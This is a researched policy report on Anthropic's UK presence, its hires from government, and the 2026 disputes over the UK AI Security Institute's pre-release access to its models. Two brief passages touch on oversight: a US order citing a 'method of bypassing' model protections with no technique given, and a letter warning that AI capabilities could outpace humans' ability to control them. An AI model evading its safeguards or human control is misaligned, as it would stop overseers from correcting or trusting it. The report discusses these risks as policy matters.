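Anthropic's British workforce grew quickly over the same period. In autumn 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 new roles across London and Dublin, without saying how many would be in each city. By April 2026 it had over 200 staff in London, about 60 of them safety researchers, and was planning to move into a new 158,000-square-foot office. The building is in the Knowledge Quarter, where Google DeepMind and Meta also have offices, and can hold up to 800 people, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026).

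The office has room for 800 people, but Anthropic has not promised to hire that many. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that this was roughly four times the number of people then working there. The company was still recruiting in October, when Koopman (2026) reported on a vacancy for an administrative assistant in *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*, though one advertisement is little evidence of how much the office has grown since April.

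The London staff include AI researchers, salespeople, a policy team and engineers who help customers use Claude. Anthropic's British customers range from startups such as incident.io and Wordsmith to the advertising group WPP and the London Stock Exchange Group. Pip White, who runs the business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, called London "one of our most important research and commercial hubs outside the US".

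Anthropic (2026) announced a Milan office in May, its sixth in Europe after London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. The Zurich office focuses on research, while the Milan team works mainly with Italian companies and developers. The London office does both kinds of work and also deals with a government that runs its own testing institute.

British ministers courted the company in 2026 after its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. CDO Magazine reported that the new office followed efforts by UK officials to attract Anthropic. Those efforts may have contributed to the expansion, but other AI companies were also expanding in London at the time. Constantin reported that AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of office space there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025. A property executive attributed the demand to the city's supply of skilled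 workers. British startups compete for the same workers, and the arriving companies are driving up those workers' pay.

The expansion also affects the government's position on access to models. Anthropic now has more staff and business in Britain to protect, so it has reason to stay on good terms with ministers. But ministers who have worked to attract the company also have reason to avoid a public quarrel if it withholds a model.

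### From Downing Street to Anthropic

As the office grew, Anthropic hired people who had shaped the government's approach to AI. Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, joined its external affairs team in May 2025, a year after leaving government, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). The committee then oversaw the jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving office.

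Sunak became a senior adviser that October, while still an MP. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) describes a paid, part-time role advising Anthropic's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends. Sunak compared it to an internal think tank. He told the committee that he would not advise on specific UK policies or have any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf. He also said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. In June 2026, DESIblitz's *The ex-Prime Minister is paid an estimated £373,000 a year* reported that he received this estimated sum in Anthropic shares.

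The committee found no sign that the job was a reward for decisions Sunak had made in office. He had met Anthropic once, at a round table with other companies in May 2023. It was more concerned about the future. Companies and governments were arguing over how to regulate AI, and a former prime minister might appear to give one company unfair access and influence. It therefore imposed these conditions:

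- Sunak may not use privileged information from his time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, use his contacts to its advantage or initiate any engagement with government on its behalf.
- For the same two years, he could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- His advice during that time had to stay within strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid conflicts with his work as prime minister.

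Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing and said other staff would handle its dealings with the government. In *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, Hersey (2025) noted that the committee had raised similar concerns about Sunak's second advisory job, at Microsoft. Sunak replied that his background in finance and technology, rather than his time in office, made him a natural fit for Anthropic.

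The conditions were strict, but the two-year restrictions began when Sunak left office in July 2024 and expired in July 2026, nine months after his appointment became public. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and as an MP he is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

The committee's reasoning is open to question where it relies on the Cabinet Office's statement that the government's agreements with Anthropic dated from after Sunak's premiership. That is true of the memorandum, but Sunak had personally announced the access pledge of June 2023, so the statement is accurate only if that pledge does not count as an agreement.

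Anthropic's appointment of Matt Clifford in September 2026 caused more trouble. Since representing Sunak at Bletchley Park, he had written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that Anthropic had made him managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, including AI.

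Officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had approved the arrangement. The science minister, McDonald (2026), explained in a letter to Onwurah that Clifford was to take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the public announcement. According to press reports, senior MPs had pressed him to go, but he said nobody had asked him to resign and that he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work.

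Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, called the Anthropic post a "global lobbying role" in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) and asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict. McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November on tighter terms, which barred ARIA from agreeing any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime. The minister said he had confidence in the safeguards but told officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

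Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI and work, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that British startups would now compete for contracts against a lobbyist with unrivalled contacts. He called for a compulsory waiting period before policymakers join companies they have regulated or made policy for. His case is strongest on ARIA, whose chair could see confidential information about young companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford is also connected to the GOV.UK assistant, because DSIT ran that tender using a method his action plan recommended. But the award came months before he joined Anthropic, and none of the critics cited here accuses him of influencing it.

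By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and abolished DSIT, the memorandum's other signatory. Narayan, now minister for AI, worked from the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department. Any binding contracts would normally pass to the successor departments, but the memorandum gave them no enforceable rights against Anthropic. How much of it survived depended on whether both sides still wanted to work together.

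## The 2026 dispute over early access and the case for a UK law

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then, British access to Claude models had depended mainly on what Anthropic was willing to give. The order showed that the US government could overrule the company. In September, American officials also took an interest in what the institute was allowed to test.

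### The June order

Anthropic confirmed the order publicly. Alencar (2026), in *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users*, reported that the company suspended the models for all users to comply. The US government had cited national security and a "method of bypassing" the model's protections. Anthropic replied that Fable had only "minor vulnerabilities" and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It said it disagreed with the order and argued that the same standard would ban other models too if officials applied it consistently.

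Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. An unnamed source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of an exemption. Later events fit that account. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", in a letter seen by Reuters and described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) that these partners were more than 100 American companies and institutions. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

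British customers therefore lost the newest public model for some weeks. The effect on Anthropic's London office is less clear. A ban on foreign nationals would, on its face, cover the company's British and European employees, but Anthropic does not appear to have explained how it treated them. The institute ran Mythos 5 in its cyber tests in late July, so any loss of access had ended by then.

The order followed a broader change in American policy. Ten days earlier, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the White House had published an executive order on advanced AI. That order gives the US government a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security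 question for the UK* (2026) concluded that the US had shown it could withdraw AI models on which British infrastructure might come to depend.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It limited Mythos 5.1 to approved members of Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies.

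The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model, but the account of British officials' fears relies on unnamed sources. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, "as quickly as possible". It did not explain why the institute had to wait.

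Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The Financial Times called it the first time the institute had missed any major model. Neither claim fits the earlier record, since Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without a British test and Google reportedly did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Mythos 5.1 may still have been the first major Anthropic model that the institute missed after regular testing began in mid-2024, but outsiders cannot easily check this. When a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 which companies had provided their latest models early, Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament.

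The government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the Financial Times report. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the prime minister acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security".

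TNW reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked Mythos 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations. The institute had obtained Mythos 5.1 by 23 October, when it published a study of the July incident that included the model. But it had lost the chance to find problems before Anthropic's partners began using the model.

### The White House request and its reversal

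On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that Washington had treated "every new frontier model" this way. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them.

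Politico relied on unnamed officials, but a British official confirmed its report to Bloomberg the next day. Sources in both governments make it fairly certain that the request was made, but its date and exact terms remain uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

It is also unclear whether the request explains how Mythos 5.1 was handled. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and the official's reference to "every new frontier model" suggests that the policy was already in force on 1 September. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Perhaps American testers had already finished with that model, or OpenAI received the request later. Some of the June controls on Mythos models may also have remained, since TNW mentions only that Washington lifted those on Fable 5. In that case, Anthropic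 would have had less choice than a voluntary request implies.

Even a strict rule that Americans test first would not have ruled out a British test before release. Anthropic could have delayed the launch until both governments had finished testing, unless the US government also objected to a delay. The company therefore seems to bear some responsibility, though a delay would have kept its American partners waiting longer for a cyber defence tool.

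Anthropic may have withheld a second model from the institute that month. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That description relies on Politico's report of the general request, and neither company answered Kelly's questions, so the evidence is much weaker than for Mythos 5.1. The press accounts also don't establish whether the institute saw Fable 5.1 before its release.

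On 11 October The Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that American developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Narayan confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue and said Britain had worked closely with the US to preserve it.

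Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he did not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome is "when you're reliant on someone else's technology". Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the change, while Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles.

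Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September. The reversal allowed Anthropic to give the institute its next model early, but as far as is publicly known, nothing new obliged it to do so.

### The promised bill

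Labour had promised such an obligation. Its 2024 election manifesto proposed "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Such a law would have addressed the weakness of the promises made at Bletchley Park.

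Two years later Britain still had no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs published on 18 November, found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety". The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of any power to halt a deployment. It praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

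Ministers have kept the option of a law open. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a security incident involving OpenAI. Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London in October, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). This wording lets ministers decide when a law is necessary, and it is weaker than the manifesto, in which the party had already concluded that binding rules were needed.

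On 29 November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but thought that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read these passages to senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors also warned in the letter that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

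The letter is relevant to early access because testing a model after release cannot prevent what the model does before the test. If development is accelerating, the institute also has less time to study each model before the next one replaces it. Neither point shows whether Britain should require access by law or negotiate it internationally.

Burnham chose to begin with negotiation. He set out four principles: humans should be able to control AI systems, developers should report what they know about risks, independent experts should check how developers manage them, and the technology should serve the public good. The third is closest to the institute's work, and he suggested the experts might work inside the companies. He called the principles "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", to continue when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He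 did not present them as a bill, though one could follow from them.

### What Anthropic has told Parliament

Burnham said he had spoken directly to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene. Anthropic's public position is broadly consistent with that. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 4 December (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White pointed out that Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and had just published five principles for AI safety legislation. One was to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, by limiting its speed.

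A legal speed limit would restrict Anthropic far more than an obligation to let the institute test its models. But White did not mention mandatory pre-release testing or say whether the company would support a British bill. She wrote that Anthropic valued its work with the institute and looked forward to continuing it, and that it had begun taking voluntary steps towards Amodei's principles. In the US, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Support for such transparency rules does not imply support for giving a foreign government the right to test models.

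The same letter showed the limits of voluntary transparency. Anthropic had let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed much of the evidence from the published report. Byrne asked for the full version. White refused, saying that the removed material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off".

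Byrne replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He asked for the report on a confidential basis by 11 December and argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but not to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. That answers White's stated objection unless Anthropic doubts that the committee can keep the report confidential. Byrne added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic could fairly reply that it volunteered for METR's review and would have less reason to do so again if outsiders could then demand everything METR saw.

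### Whether a law could have secured Mythos 5.1

After Mythos 5.1 was withheld, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, argued that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, American tests cannot fully replace British ones.

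Newton-Rex is right that the institute cannot compel anyone, but it has still had influence. Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards after working closely with government testers. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to write one that secured the same willingness to help. A company forced to cooperate might supply only the legal minimum.

A law's effect on Mythos 5.1 would have depended on which models it covered. The simplest version would cover models that a company offers in Britain. That would have excluded Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It would have included Fable 5.1, another configuration of the same model, if Anthropic sold it to British customers. Parliament could therefore have required any company selling a model in Britain to give the institute the model's less protected versions as well. Such a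 rule would probably have covered Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic could have avoided it by keeping Fable 5.1 off the British market.

A broader law could apply to any frontier developer doing business in the UK, wherever it offers a given model. The committee cautioned that most leading models come from firms based in the US and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain has more power over Anthropic than over a company with no British presence, because Anthropic has an office, customers and a government project in London. Ministers could fine its British business or restrict its sales. But restricting sales would also hurt British users, including the government, which uses Claude for services on GOV.UK.

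A UK law would have improved the institute's chances of getting access but not guaranteed it, because Anthropic must also obey American law. In September the White House made a request, and a British legal duty would have given Anthropic a solid reason to decline it. In June, however, the US issued an order. If it had issued another for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have had to break either American or British law, and as an American company it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government. Washington could also have responded to a British statute by turning its request into an order.

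A more modest law could have required Anthropic to notify the government before releasing a frontier model and to explain any decision to leave the institute out. Parliament would then have learned of the omission from an official notice instead of a newspaper. MPs also struggle to get information from the institute. Byrne complained in a letter of 7 September that it had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting (Business and Trade Committee (2026)).

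Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, doubts that the present arrangement will last. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and described any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years as "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The quick reversal in October counts against the strongest version of this prediction. But Narayan concedes much of McBride's point by being cautious about permanence himself, and a law that provoked Washington could make the problem worse.

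Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute useful in ways that depend less on early access. It could help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, and it could study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Testers in several countries, including the US, already use its evaluation software, Inspect. Such work would give American companies and officials more reason to keep cooperating, but the institute could not use it to find out what an unreleased Claude model can do.
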